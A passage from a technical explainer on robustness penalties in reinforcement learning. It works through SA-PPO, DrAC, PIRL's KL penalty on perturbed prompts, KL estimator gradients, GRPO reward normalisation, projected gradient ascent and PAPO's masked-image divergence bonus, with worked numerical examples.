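The Humanoid policy kept 92% of its reward under attack, compared with 17% for PPO. The penalty did not reduce clean reward here, although it had reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The convex version gave mostly similar results, but its clean reward on Walker2d was slightly below PPO's. Reinforcement learning results vary widely between runs, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained each method at least 15 times per robot. Most of the SA-PPO policies withstood attack better than the PPO ones.

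The SA-PPO paper also tests PPO trained on attacked observations without a penalty. When half of the training steps were attacked, the Humanoid policy scored only 234 even with no attack during evaluation, and the Walker2d policy received a negative reward. SA-PPO gathers its experience from true observations and uses altered ones only in the penalty, so the adversary does not corrupt the data the policy learns from.

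The penalty targets the observation that changes the policy's output most, which is not necessarily the one that does most harm. On Hopper, SA-PPO earned a reward of 2,997 under a searched attack that maximises the divergence it penalises, but only 1,403 under a different attack that estimates the long-run value of each action and steers the robot towards bad ones. Testing with random noise alone would have made even ordinary PPO look robust, because noise barely affected its reward on Hopper, which was still 2,915.

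### Augmented observations without an adversary

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar penalty for a different purpose, to help policies trained on 200 levels of a video game cope with new levels. They perturbed the images with ordinary edits, such as cropping or shifting the colours, and did not search for the worst edit. An edit is suitable only if it preserves both the right action and the expected reward. Mirroring the screen, for example, can reverse the correct move by swapping left and right.

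Simply feeding edited images to PPO can distort its ratio of an action's current probability to its old one. This ratio should be 1 before the first update, when the current and old policies are identical. Suppose the policy gives "jump" a probability of 0.30 on the original image and 0.06 on a recoloured copy. Using the copy for the numerator and the original for the denominator gives a ratio of 0.2, as if training had already cut the probability to a fifth, although no weight has changed.

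DrAC computes the PPO objective on original images only and uses edited copies of them in two penalties. The first is the KL divergence between the action distributions on the original and the copy. The second is the squared difference between the future rewards that PPO's value network estimates for the two images.

The table gives average scores on unseen levels of the 16 Procgen games, with ordinary PPO set to 100. Each augmented method used the best edit for each game.

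| Method | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Edited images fed directly to PPO | 131.3 |
| DrAC, both penalties | 138.1 |
| DrAC, policy penalty only | 126.6 |
| DrAC, reward-estimate penalty only | 115.4 |

The full method did best, but its lead over plain augmentation was smaller than the standard deviation of either score (about 10). The advantage was clearer in three games that Raileanu and colleagues examined more closely. With edits that removed or scrambled colour, plain augmentation did much worse than ordinary PPO, while DrAC matched or beat PPO.

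The policy penalty alone averaged slightly less than plain augmentation. This matters for GRPO, which cannot use the other penalty because it has no network for estimating future reward. The choice of edit mattered even more. DrAC averaged 103.4 with randomly chosen edits and 139.7 when a procedure learned during training which edit to use.

### From observations to prompts

A prompt corresponds to the observation in these control problems, and the question it expresses corresponds to the true state. Rewording the pens question changes the prompt but not the number of pens, so the verifier still checks for 84. A developer can therefore follow the basic design of SA-PPO and DrAC, computing the reward objective on clean inputs and using perturbed inputs only in the penalty. The search also still needs a random start, because the divergence is zero for any model when the clean and perturbed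 prompts are identical.

The search for perturbations is harder to transfer to text. A pixel's value can change by 3% of its range and still be valid, but no word lies 3% of the way from "seven" to "eight". To produce real sentences, a program has to try substitutions or use another model to generate paraphrases. Gradient search works only on embeddings, as in SMART, and may end at a point that doesn't correspond to any text.

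The size of the output space is a larger obstacle. The divergence is a sum over ten labels on CIFAR-10 and over 15 actions in Procgen, and for the robots a formula gives it exactly. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10²⁵⁰⁰ responses of 500 tokens, far too many to sum over. Training code has to estimate the divergence from samples or compare next-token distributions along a single text. For summarisation, R3F could use the human-written summary as that text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and it might never have written the same ones under a changed prompt.

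Text also has no good substitute for the limit ε. Capping the change to each pixel at 0.031 reasonably guarantees that a photograph of a truck still shows a truck. In the pens question, replacing "7 packs" with "8 packs" changes one token and makes the answer 84 wrong, whereas the complete rewording changes nearly every token and leaves 84 correct. A limit on the number of changed tokens would therefore allow the harmful edit and exclude the harmless one. A small enough ball around the embeddings probably excludes "8 packs", but it also excludes almost every paraphrase that a user would type.

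## Measuring divergence between two sets of text predictions

A language model produces a new distribution at every token. A developer who wants to penalise the divergence between its predictions under two prompts must therefore choose a direction for the KL, a text to score under both prompts, and a way to combine hundreds of token-level values. These choices affect the size of the penalty and sometimes which behaviour it encourages.

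### Which distribution comes first

Suppose the model considers only two answers to the pens question. After the clean wording it gives 84 a probability of 0.9 and 74 a probability of 0.1. After the perturbed wording the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The two directions are

KL(perturbed ‖ clean) = 0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.311 nats

KL(clean ‖ perturbed) = 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.226 nats

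KL divergence averages the log ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. The perturbed-first divergence is therefore large when the model gives an answer substantial probability under the perturbed prompt but almost none under the clean prompt. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 under the clean prompt and 0.6 and 0.4 under the perturbed prompt, the perturbed-first divergence is 2.09 nats and the clean-first divergence is 0.50 nats.

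The clean-first divergence is large when the model assigns substantial probability to an answer on the clean prompt but almost none on the perturbed prompt. If the model splits its probability evenly between two answers on the clean prompt and gives one of them 0.999 on the perturbed prompt, the clean-first divergence is 2.76 nats and the perturbed-first divergence is 0.69 nats. A clean-first penalty therefore encourages the model to keep all the answers it gave to the clean prompt, while a perturbed-first penalty is more lenient if it concentrates on one of them.

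A large penalty does not always produce a strong correction. The model converts a raw score for each answer into probabilities, so the strength of the correction depends on the penalty's gradient with respect to 84's raw-score lead over 74. With the clean side fixed, this gradient is 0.43 in size for the perturbed-first penalty and 0.30 for the clean-first one. If the perturbed wording makes the model confidently wrong, so that it assigns a probability of only 0.01 to 84, the perturbed-first penalty grows to 2.22 nats but its gradient shrinks to 0.07. The clean-first gradient grows to 0.89.

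The perturbed-first order, which Tang and colleagues use in PIRL, is therefore weak against the most confident reversals. The task reward would seldom help in these cases either, because a group of 16 responses to the perturbed prompt would contain a correct one only about 15% of the time.

SMART and R3F avoid choosing a direction by adding the two divergences, which gives 0.54 nats in the example. The Jensen-Shannon divergence instead compares each distribution with their average, here 0.75 and 0.25, and takes the mean of the two results, which gives 0.063 nats. It can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, even if the two distributions have no answer in common. This limit keeps a single extreme token from dominating the update, but a penalty weight chosen for KL would be far too small for Jensen-Shannon values. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites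 a 2024 fine-tuning method by Qiang and colleagues that uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

### From one token to a whole response

The divergence between two distributions over whole responses breaks down into token-level divergences through the chain rule:

KL(perturbed ‖ clean) = Σₜ average over prefixes of KL( perturbedₜ ‖ cleanₜ )

A prefix is the response text before token t, and perturbedₜ and cleanₜ are the next-token distributions given that prefix under the perturbed and clean prompts, respectively.

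The predictions for the clean and perturbed prompts must be conditioned on the same response prefix. Suppose the model answers the clean prompt with "The answer is 84" and the perturbed one with "You have 84 pens". If each prompt were paired with its own response, the predictions compared at the third position would be those following "The answer" and those following "You have". The divergence would be large only because the first two words were different.

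The chain rule also requires the policy to generate the prefixes under the prompt whose distribution comes first in the divergence. A two-token response, in which the model first chooses a method and then gives a number, shows what happens otherwise.

| Choice | Clean prompt | Perturbed prompt | KL(perturbed ‖ clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token: "Multiply" or "Add" | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.311 |
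| After "Multiply": 84 or 74 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0 |
| After "Add": 84 or 74 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.511 |

The model chooses "Add" 40% of the time under the perturbed prompt, so the full divergence is 0.311 + 0.4 · 0.511 ≈ 0.516 nats, which matches a direct sum over the four possible responses. If the prefixes are generated under the clean prompt instead, only 10% of them contain "Add", and the result is 0.311 + 0.1 · 0.511 ≈ 0.362 nats. This is not the full divergence in either direction, which is 0.516 nats with the perturbed distribution first and 0.263 nats with the clean distribution first.

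Training code can also use teacher forcing, feeding the model a fixed text and reading off its next-token distribution at each position. Forcing the text "Multiply 84" gives 0.311 nats, and forcing "Add 84" gives 0.822. A single forced text measures disagreement only at its own positions, so a penalty computed on "Multiply 84" leaves out any disagreement that follows "Add", however large.

### PIRL's penalty

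Tang and colleagues' robustness penalty, which is equation 8 in their paper, is

penalty = (1/T) · Σₜ average over prefixes of KL( perturbedₜ ‖ stop-gradient(cleanₜ) )

where T is the number of tokens in the response. It differs from the chain rule in its prefixes, its division by T and its stop-gradient.

Tang and colleagues use teacher-forced prefixes and accept that the result no longer equals the divergence between whole responses. They do not say where the prefixes come from. They could come from the responses that the model has already written under the perturbed prompt for the GRPO loss. Those responses would fit the chain rule closely at the first update, but less well at later updates on the same batch, because the policy would have changed by then. Even at first, they would not be exact samples from the policy, because PIRL generates text at a temperature of 0.9, which slightly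 favours likely tokens, and excludes the least likely ones.

Dividing by T stops long responses from getting a larger penalty merely because they have more tokens. In the two-token example, it reduces 0.516 to 0.258. With several responses, a developer must also choose how to average across them. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a total divergence of 10 nats, and another has 900 tokens and a total of 9. Averaging their per-token divergences of 0.10 and 0.01 gives 0.055, while dividing the combined 19 nats by all 1,000 tokens gives 0.019.

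The reward objective involves the same choice. GRPO averages within each response before averaging across responses, while its variant DAPO pools the tokens of the whole group, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes. Averaging within responses makes each token of the short response count nine times as much as each token of the long one.

The stop-gradient treats the clean-prompt anchor as a constant, which changes the direction of the update but not the value of the penalty. Without the stop-gradient, the model could reduce the penalty by making its clean output worse. In the two-answer example, the gradient would raise 84's lead under the perturbed prompt with a strength of 0.43, but would also lower it under the clean prompt with a strength of 0.30. The two probabilities of 84 would meet somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9.

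The protection is incomplete because the same weights process both prompts. An update computed only from the perturbed side still changes those weights, which can shift the clean output. The next update uses the shifted output as its anchor. Only the task reward, or a reference penalty on the clean prompt, would directly resist a gradual decline in the clean output.

### Exact sums and sampled estimates

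PIRL's formula compares the full next-token distributions at each position by summing over the whole vocabulary. This gives the exact divergence for that prefix, but it takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a response of 4,096 tokens, the longest PIRL generates in training, the scores for one prompt take up about 0.8 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Using only the token the model wrote takes less compute. Let r be that token's probability under the perturbed prompt divided by its probability under the clean one. Three common estimates of KL(perturbed ‖ clean), k1, k2 and k3, are simple functions of r. In the table, the average columns weight 84 by 0.6 and 74 by 0.4, their probabilities under the perturbed prompt, because the model writes the token under that prompt. The last column gives the average gradient towards 84 when the estimate is a term in the loss.

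| Estimate | If the token is 84 | If the token is 74 | Average value | Average gradient towards 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = ln r | −0.405 | 1.386 | 0.311 | 0 |
| k2 = ½ (ln r)² | 0.082 | 0.961 | 0.434 | 0.43 |
| k3 = 1/r + ln r − 1 | 0.095 | 0.636 | 0.311 | 0.30 |
| Exact sum | | | 0.311 | 0.43 |

An estimator can give the right value for the divergence but the wrong gradient when used as a loss term. k1 is correct on average, but its average gradient is zero, so it adds noise without any correction. k3 also has the right value, but its gradient is 0.30, which is the gradient of the clean-first divergence. k2 has the right gradient, even though its value is wrong.

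*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradients of these estimates for the reference penalty. Its formulas show that k3's average gradient is always that of the divergence in the opposite direction. A developer who writes a perturbed-first penalty with k3 is therefore training with a clean-first one. That could help against confident reversals, where the clean-first gradient is much stronger, but the gradient would be erratic. When 84 has a probability of 0.01, nearly all of the gradient comes from the one sampled token in a hundred that is 84, which contributes a gradient of about 88.

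According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), developers often prefer k3 because it varies less than k1, and popular GRPO implementations use k3 for the reference penalty. The open-source training library verl can report the value of k3 while applying the gradient of k2.

These results apply to the robustness penalty under two conditions. The derivations treat the reference model as a constant, so the clean distribution must have a stop-gradient. They also assume that the tokens are sampled from the current policy, so the responses must be generated from the perturbed prompt. If the responses come from the clean prompt instead, the natural choice is the clean-first divergence estimated with −ln r, which gives the correct value and gradient on average.

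Reusing a batch breaks the second condition after the first update. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that the token-level gradient can be corrected by multiplying each token's estimate by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. Correcting for whole responses requires the product of all these ratios, which varies widely when responses are long. The exact sum over the vocabulary doesn't rely on sampled tokens to estimate the divergence at each position, but the prefixes may still come from the old model.

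### A term in the loss or a deduction from the reward

PIRL adds its penalty to the loss as a separate term. A developer could instead reduce each response's reward by λ times its divergence and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This causes a problem with GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose all four responses to the pens question are correct, and their divergences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 nats. Without a penalty, every advantage is zero. With the penalty, the rewards differ slightly, and normalisation rescales them to a standard deviation of 1. The advantages become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether λ is 1 or 0.001. On questions that the model always gets right, the size of λ therefore has no effect, provided it is large enough to outweigh the tiny constant in the denominator.

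In mixed groups λ matters, but its effective size depends on how many of the responses to a question are correct. If half are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so GRPO roughly doubles the deduction. If one of 16 is correct, GRPO multiplies the deduction by about four.

In Yao and colleagues' general account of the problem, GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 maximises 2 · arcsin(√p) rather than p, the probability of a correct response, because of its normalisation. This function rises most steeply when p is near 0 or 1. The normalisation distorts a deduction made before it in the same way, but not one made afterwards.

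Three Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, all collapsed during training on mathematics problems when the reference penalty was deducted from the reward, but none did when it was a loss term. The normalisation argument applies equally to the robustness penalty, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the developer deducts. The collapses are weaker evidence about the robustness penalty, since the divergence between predictions for two prompts may differ in both size and spread from drift from a reference model.

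An ordinary loss term also omits part of the divergence's gradient, because it penalises a disagreement where it occurs but not the earlier choice that led to it. In the two-token example, choosing "Add" leads to a further disagreement of 0.511 nats at the next token. The loss term's gradient towards "Multiply" at the first token is 0.43, compared with 0.55 for the full divergence.

Yao and colleagues' method, FRPO, restores the missing part by adjusting each token's advantage, after the normalisation, for the log ratios of that token and all later ones. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the largest model solved 45.2% of problems at least once in 16 attempts with FRPO and 22.0% with the ordinary loss term. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with the loss term, solving 50.9% compared with 42.2% with FRPO.

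A robustness penalty has the same gap if its purpose is to reduce the divergence between whole responses. It is less clear that a developer should close this gap, because the extra gradient steers the model towards text after which its predictions under the two prompts agree. That text could be a sound method of calculation or a stock refusal.

Yao and colleagues also compared the two directions of the reference penalty on the smallest model and found that putting the trained policy first worked better. They suggest that the opposite direction keeps the model's predictions too spread out for mathematics. This is weak evidence about the robustness penalty, which compares the model with its own current output on another wording of the input. That output usually becomes less spread out as training proceeds.

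### What an average over tokens hides

A wrong answer can depend on very few tokens. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, and the clean and perturbed prompts produce identical predictions at every token except the answer. There, the probability of 84 is 0.9 under the clean prompt and 0.1 under the perturbed one. The divergence at that token is 1.76 nats, but the average over the response is 0.009. A second response whose wording varies harmlessly, by 0.02 nats at every token, has an average more than twice as high and so receives a larger penalty.

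Li and colleagues make this objection to penalties on whole outputs. They worked on summarisation, where a perturbed prompt may leave most of a summary intact but change a name, a number or the conclusion. Their method, S²R², looks for the parts that change most:

1. Feed the model the same reference summary after the clean and the perturbed prompt.
2. Split the summary into segments at punctuation marks.
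3. Represent each segment by the average of the model's internal activations over its tokens.
4. Match the segments from the two runs and measure how far each one has moved.
5. Penalise the segments that moved most.

Li and colleagues report that S²R² made models more robust to typing errors, deleted words, synonyms and paraphrases, and that these gains transferred to other datasets better than those from methods that compare whole outputs. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. S²R² also limits how large those matrices grow, and it measures distance between activations rather than KL divergence. The results support comparing parts of a response, but they do not show that a segment-level KL penalty would work in reinforcement learning.

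A reinforcement-learning version would need a way to find the tokens that matter, possibly by using uncertainty. In *ARES*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the points where a model's reasoning could branch. The entropy of a single token was a noisy signal because it was often high at punctuation or in formulas. Average entropy over four to eight consecutive tokens identified the branching points better, but averaging over 16 to 32 tokens blurred them. However, entropy under one prompt doesn't measure how much the predictions differ between two prompts. A model can assign nearly all its probability to 84 after one wording and to 74 after another, and both distributions would have low entropy.

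The opposite error is to penalise differences that don't matter. In the two-token example, a response can reach 84 by either method. Across both methods, the total probability of 84 is 0.945 under the clean prompt and 0.77 under the perturbed one. The divergence between the answers is therefore 0.171 nats, while the divergence between whole responses is 0.516 nats, so two thirds of the penalty comes from differences in how the model reached its answer. With real paraphrases the share could be higher. If a casual question leads the model to open with "You'd have" and a formal one with "There are", the token-level divergence is large even if both responses end in 84.

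The answer divergence cannot exceed the divergence between whole responses if the same rule extracts the answer from both, because discarding the wording cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Reducing the full divergence to zero would therefore also reduce the answer divergence to zero. This guarantee doesn't apply to PIRL's penalty, because its prefixes are teacher-forced, and Tang and colleagues leave open whether reducing the penalty reduces disagreement between answers.

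Comparing answers directly would avoid penalising differences in wording, but it is hard to do during training. The probability of the answer 84 is a sum over every response that ends in 84, so a program can only estimate it by sampling responses and counting those that do. With 16 responses per prompt, the estimates are rough, and if 74 appears under the perturbed prompt but never under the clean one, the estimated perturbed-first divergence is infinite. Counts also have no gradient. Token-level divergence gives a usable gradient at every position, which is why Tang and colleagues chose it.

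## Choosing and generating the perturbed input

The perturbed prompts determine which input changes the robustness penalty covers. For example, a penalty computed only on prompts with typing errors does not directly cover full rewordings. Perturbed inputs usually come from one of five sources.

| Source | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on embeddings or pixels | Small shifts in arbitrary directions | Seldom hits the shifts that do most harm |
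| Rule-based edits | Typing errors, added sentences, cropped images | Covers only what someone wrote a rule for |
| Paraphrases from another model | Wordings that a user might type | May change the meaning |
| A pool of templates | The fixed text and answer format around a question | Leaves the question itself as it was |
| Gradient search on embeddings | The most harmful shifts it can find nearby | May match no real wording |

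Random noise is a weak perturbation because embeddings have many dimensions. An instruction of 25 tokens with 4,000 numbers per token has 100,000 dimensions. A random direction in that space typically has only about 0.3% of its length (1/√100,000) along any one harmful direction.

Rule-based edits are suitable only under certain conditions. For their tests, Tang and colleagues rotate an image only if the question doesn't depend on its orientation, and they use safeguards to protect the relevant region when cropping. They also insert plausible but irrelevant sentences into the text, expand four answer options to six and shuffle the options. Shuffling is safe for a test, where the program can update the correct letter, but not for a penalty that compares tokens. If the right option moves from B to D, the penalty would train the model to keep answering B. Turning a multiple-choice question into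 an open-ended one keeps the answer but can make the question harder.

Paraphrases from another model come closest to what users type, but they need checking, for example with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. Tang and colleagues include rewrites filtered this way among the changes their ideal objective should cover, but PIRL does not train on any. It draws one of five templates for each question and then runs a gradient search around the templated question, which is therefore the clean prompt in its penalty.

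### Projected gradient ascent

Projected gradient ascent looks for the worst perturbation within a fixed limit. It needs a quantity to increase, such as lost reward or divergence from the clean output, and a set of allowed perturbations. PIRL uses an L2 ball, which contains every perturbation δ whose length is at most a radius ε. Length here has its ordinary meaning, the square root of the sum of the squared components. The search has five steps:

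1. Start with δ at zero or at a small random vector.
2. Compute the gradient g, the direction in which the quantity rises fastest from the current δ.
3. Move along it, replacing δ with δ + η · g, where η is the step size.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the final δ.

For example, a perturbation of two numbers might be limited to a ball of radius 1 and updated with a step size of 0.2. If the gradient at zero is (3, 4), the first step leads to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and needs no correction. If the gradient there is (4, 1), the second step leads to (1.4, 1.0), which has length 1.72. Dividing by 1.72 brings it back to the edge of the ball at (0.81, 0.58). TRADES limits each pixel separately, so with a limit of 1 its projection would cut (1.4, 1.0) to (1.0,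 1.0).

The search follows the local slope, so it can stop at a nearby peak and miss a worse perturbation elsewhere in the ball.

### PIRL's adversary

PIRL's adversary changes only the embeddings of the instruction, the part of the prompt that tells the model how to present its answer. The image, the question, the correct answer and the answer format that the verifier expects stay fixed. In the pens example, the adversary could shift the embeddings of "Put your final answer in curly braces" but not those of "7 packs".

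The adversary looks for the instruction that gives the lowest expected reward. PIRL's reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the requested format, and −1 if the verifier finds no answer. A separate entailment model adds at most 0.01 based on the meaning of the response.

A program cannot differentiate this reward directly, because the model samples discrete tokens and the verifier applies a fixed rule. Tang and colleagues estimate the gradient from samples with REINFORCE, a standard method in reinforcement learning:

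g ≈ (1/G) · Σᵢ (average reward of the other responses − Rᵢ) · ∇ ln π(yᵢ | perturbed prompt)

G is the number of sampled responses, and Rᵢ is the reward of response yᵢ. The last factor is the change to the embeddings that would make yᵢ more likely, and ordinary backpropagation can compute this change.

If three of four responses are correct and one is wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, ignoring the small bonus for meaning. Each response's weight is the average reward of the other three minus its own reward. The wrong response gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each correct response gets 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. The step therefore moves the instruction's embeddings in a direction that makes the wrong response more likely and the correct ones less likely.

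The paper gives these settings for the search:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting perturbation | Zero |
| Radius of the ball | 10% of the median instruction-embedding norm (length) |
| Steps per search | 4 |
| Step size | 0.00005 |
| Responses per gradient estimate | 4 |
| Frequency | Once every 4 policy updates |
| Extra training time | About 25% over plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

The radius came from small manual trials on validation questions. Its definition doesn't specify whether it is 10% of the norm of one token's embedding or of the whole instruction's. In the first case, a perturbation spread evenly over 25 tokens would shift each by only about 2% (10% divided by √25). In the second, each token could shift by about 10%.

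It is also unclear whether four steps are enough to reach the edge of the ball. With a step size of 0.00005, reaching a radius of 0.1 would require gradients with an average length of at least 500. The perturbations in training may therefore have been much smaller than the radius, but Tang and colleagues do not report the gradient lengths or how often the projection took effect.

The search requires four extra responses and a backward pass at each step, for a total of 16 extra responses per prompt. The model then writes another 16 responses under the final perturbed prompt for the GRPO loss. PIRL keeps that perturbation fixed for the next four policy updates, which saves time, but the later updates use a perturbation found against a slightly older model.

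Because each estimate uses only four responses, a step meant to lower the expected reward can raise it. Tang and colleagues therefore call the procedure a local search heuristic and do not claim that it finds the worst case. They also mention an optional version that learns a distribution of perturbations, so that training is not limited to a single attack each time.

The estimate works poorly on easy questions. When all four responses are correct, their rewards differ only by the bonus of up to 0.01, so δ barely moves. If the model gets a question right 95% of the time, all 16 responses in the search are correct with probability 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. When they are, the perturbed prompt is almost identical to the clean one, and the penalty is close to zero regardless of how the model would respond to a real rewording. A robustness penalty can in principle act on questions that the model always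 gets right, but this adversary produces very little divergence to penalise.

Tang and colleagues compared models trained with perturbations to the image, the instruction or both. Perturbing the instruction gave most of the robustness to rewording, and perturbing the image as well helped only marginally on reworded prompts. Robustness to image changes required perturbing images in training.

Even for instructions, the ball of perturbed embeddings only roughly approximates real rewordings. A perturbed embedding may not correspond to any text, and the perturbation can't add, remove or reorder tokens, while almost every paraphrase does at least one of these. Tang and colleagues suggest a gradient-guided search over meaning-preserving word substitutions as future work. Each perturbed prompt would then be a real sentence, but the method would have to generate and check the candidates.

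### Searching for low reward or for large divergence

TRADES and SA-PPO search for the perturbation that changes the output most, whether or not the change is harmful. Suppose the model has three possible responses to the pens question, and the search can choose between two perturbations. A correct response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

| Perturbation | "There are 84" | "You have 84" | "There are 74" | Expected reward | KL(perturbed ‖ clean) |
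|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Alters the phrasing | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.27 |
| Alters the answer | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

A reward search would choose the perturbation that makes 74 more likely. A divergence search would instead choose the one that alters the phrasing, and training would then penalise a harmless difference in wording. This problem is more serious for language models than for the image classifiers that TRADES protects, because a classifier has only one way to express each label.

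A divergence search, though, needs no verifier or new responses, because its gradient comes from backpropagating through the next-token distributions along an existing text. It also works on questions that the model always gets right. But it needs a random start, as in TRADES, whereas PIRL can start from a zero perturbation because the expected reward usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean prompt.

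If a thorough search for the largest divergence finds only small values after training, the model's output probably changes little anywhere in the ball. A small penalty in PIRL is weaker evidence of this, because PIRL measures the divergence at a point chosen for low reward, and the divergence could be much larger elsewhere in the ball.

PIRL's reward may also bias the search towards instructions that cause formatting errors. The reward falls by 2 when a correct response becomes one with no readable answer, but only by 1 when it becomes a wrong answer in the right format. The instruction with the lowest expected reward may therefore be one that makes the model misuse curly braces without affecting its arithmetic.

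### Changes that should alter the output

Either search can go wrong if the allowed perturbations include edits that change the question's meaning. The answer to "Which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11?" is 0.9, but replacing "larger" with "smaller" makes it 0.11. As with the change from seven packs to seventeen, the penalty would then reinforce a wrong answer. A reward search would even favour the edit, because a verifier still using 0.9 as the reference answer would give no reward for the correct answer, 0.11.

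Leaving the question unchanged, as PIRL does, removes most of this risk, but instructions can also affect the right answer, for example by specifying whether to give a length in metres or centimetres.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, defined the problem precisely for image classifiers. They call a perturbation semantic if it changes the label given by an oracle, such as a human judge, and nuisance if it does not. A classifier is too sensitive if a nuisance perturbation changes its output, and too invariant if a semantic one does not.

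To show excessive invariance, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer contains one number per class, used to make the prediction, and many other numbers that don't affect it. They combined the class numbers from one photograph with the other numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse to produce an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of the well-known VGG19. A gradient search produced the same failure in an ordinary network that cannot run backwards.

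These networks had no robustness penalty. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the fault to the usual training loss, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the relevant evidence. Robustness training can make this fault worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to perturbations that change the input's meaning than classifiers without this training.

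Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give the clearest measurements in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each digit, they looked for the nearest image of a different digit, allowing slight shifts and rotations, then altered the original towards it. An attack succeeded if at least about 70% of the people judging the result agreed on a new label. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but robust models still labelled it 3.

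Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter its correct prediction. The classifier agreed with the human labels on only 60% of images altered within that limit by the automatic attack, and on 12% of images altered by hand, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The guarantee was valid, but the limit was wide enough to allow changes that turned one digit into another, and on those images the guaranteed prediction was wrong.

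A limit of 0.4 is unusually large, but the problem also occurs at smaller limits. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models robust to changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to such attacks than undefended ones. They also proved that finding a distance measure that avoids the problem is as hard as solving the original task. If a measure always placed inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different answers, one could classify a new input perfectly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class.

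They argue that data augmentation may reduce both faults, because its edits can be based on an input's meaning instead of a fixed radius. For language models, this favours checked paraphrases over a larger embedding ball. However, the evidence comes from digit classifiers, and none of these three papers tests a language model or a penalty on generated text.

### Rewarding divergence when part of the image is hidden

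A model that answers questions about a picture should respond differently when most of the picture is missing. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore reward divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs instead of penalising it. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and classified 200 of its errors by hand. In 67% of them, the model had misread the image, for example by assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle.

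Their method, PAPO, blacks out about 60% of the image in small square patches chosen at random. It scores the model's response twice, once with the full image and once with the masked one, and adds this term to the quantity that training maximises:

γ · KL( output with full image ‖ output with masked image )

PAPO uses the same kind of comparison as PIRL, but its perturbation removes information that the answer depends on, so it rewards divergence instead of penalising it. To earn this bonus, the model has to write responses that would be less likely without the full image. The bonus has a weight γ of 0.01 or 0.02.

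Wang and colleagues chose masking over Gaussian noise because the contents of a noisy image often remain recognisable. Masking random patches worked better than masking the regions that a separate vision model had picked out as most important. Masking 60% to 80% of the image worked best. A completely black image gave smaller gains and led to collapse sooner, since it rewards the model for reacting to the presence of a picture regardless of its content.

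The table shows average accuracy in per cent across the benchmarks. The first five rows are the main results, and the last three compare PAPO with stronger baselines.

| Model | Baseline | Baseline score | With PAPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 | 2.8 |
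| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO, no reference penalty | 50.2 | 53.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO, no reference penalty | 61.3 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO with an entropy term | 62.3 | 63.2 | 0.9 |

PAPO's abstract reports relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5%, but the top figure depends on a DAPO run that collapsed late in training. Adding a term that discourages high entropy delayed the collapse and cut PAPO's lead from 8.2 points to 0.9. Removing the reference penalty from GRPO had a similar effect on the 7-billion-parameter model, although the smaller model kept its full gain. Much of the larger model's 2.9-point gain over GRPO comes from one object-counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. PAPO therefore improves image reading on some tasks, but its broad gain on the larger model is modest.

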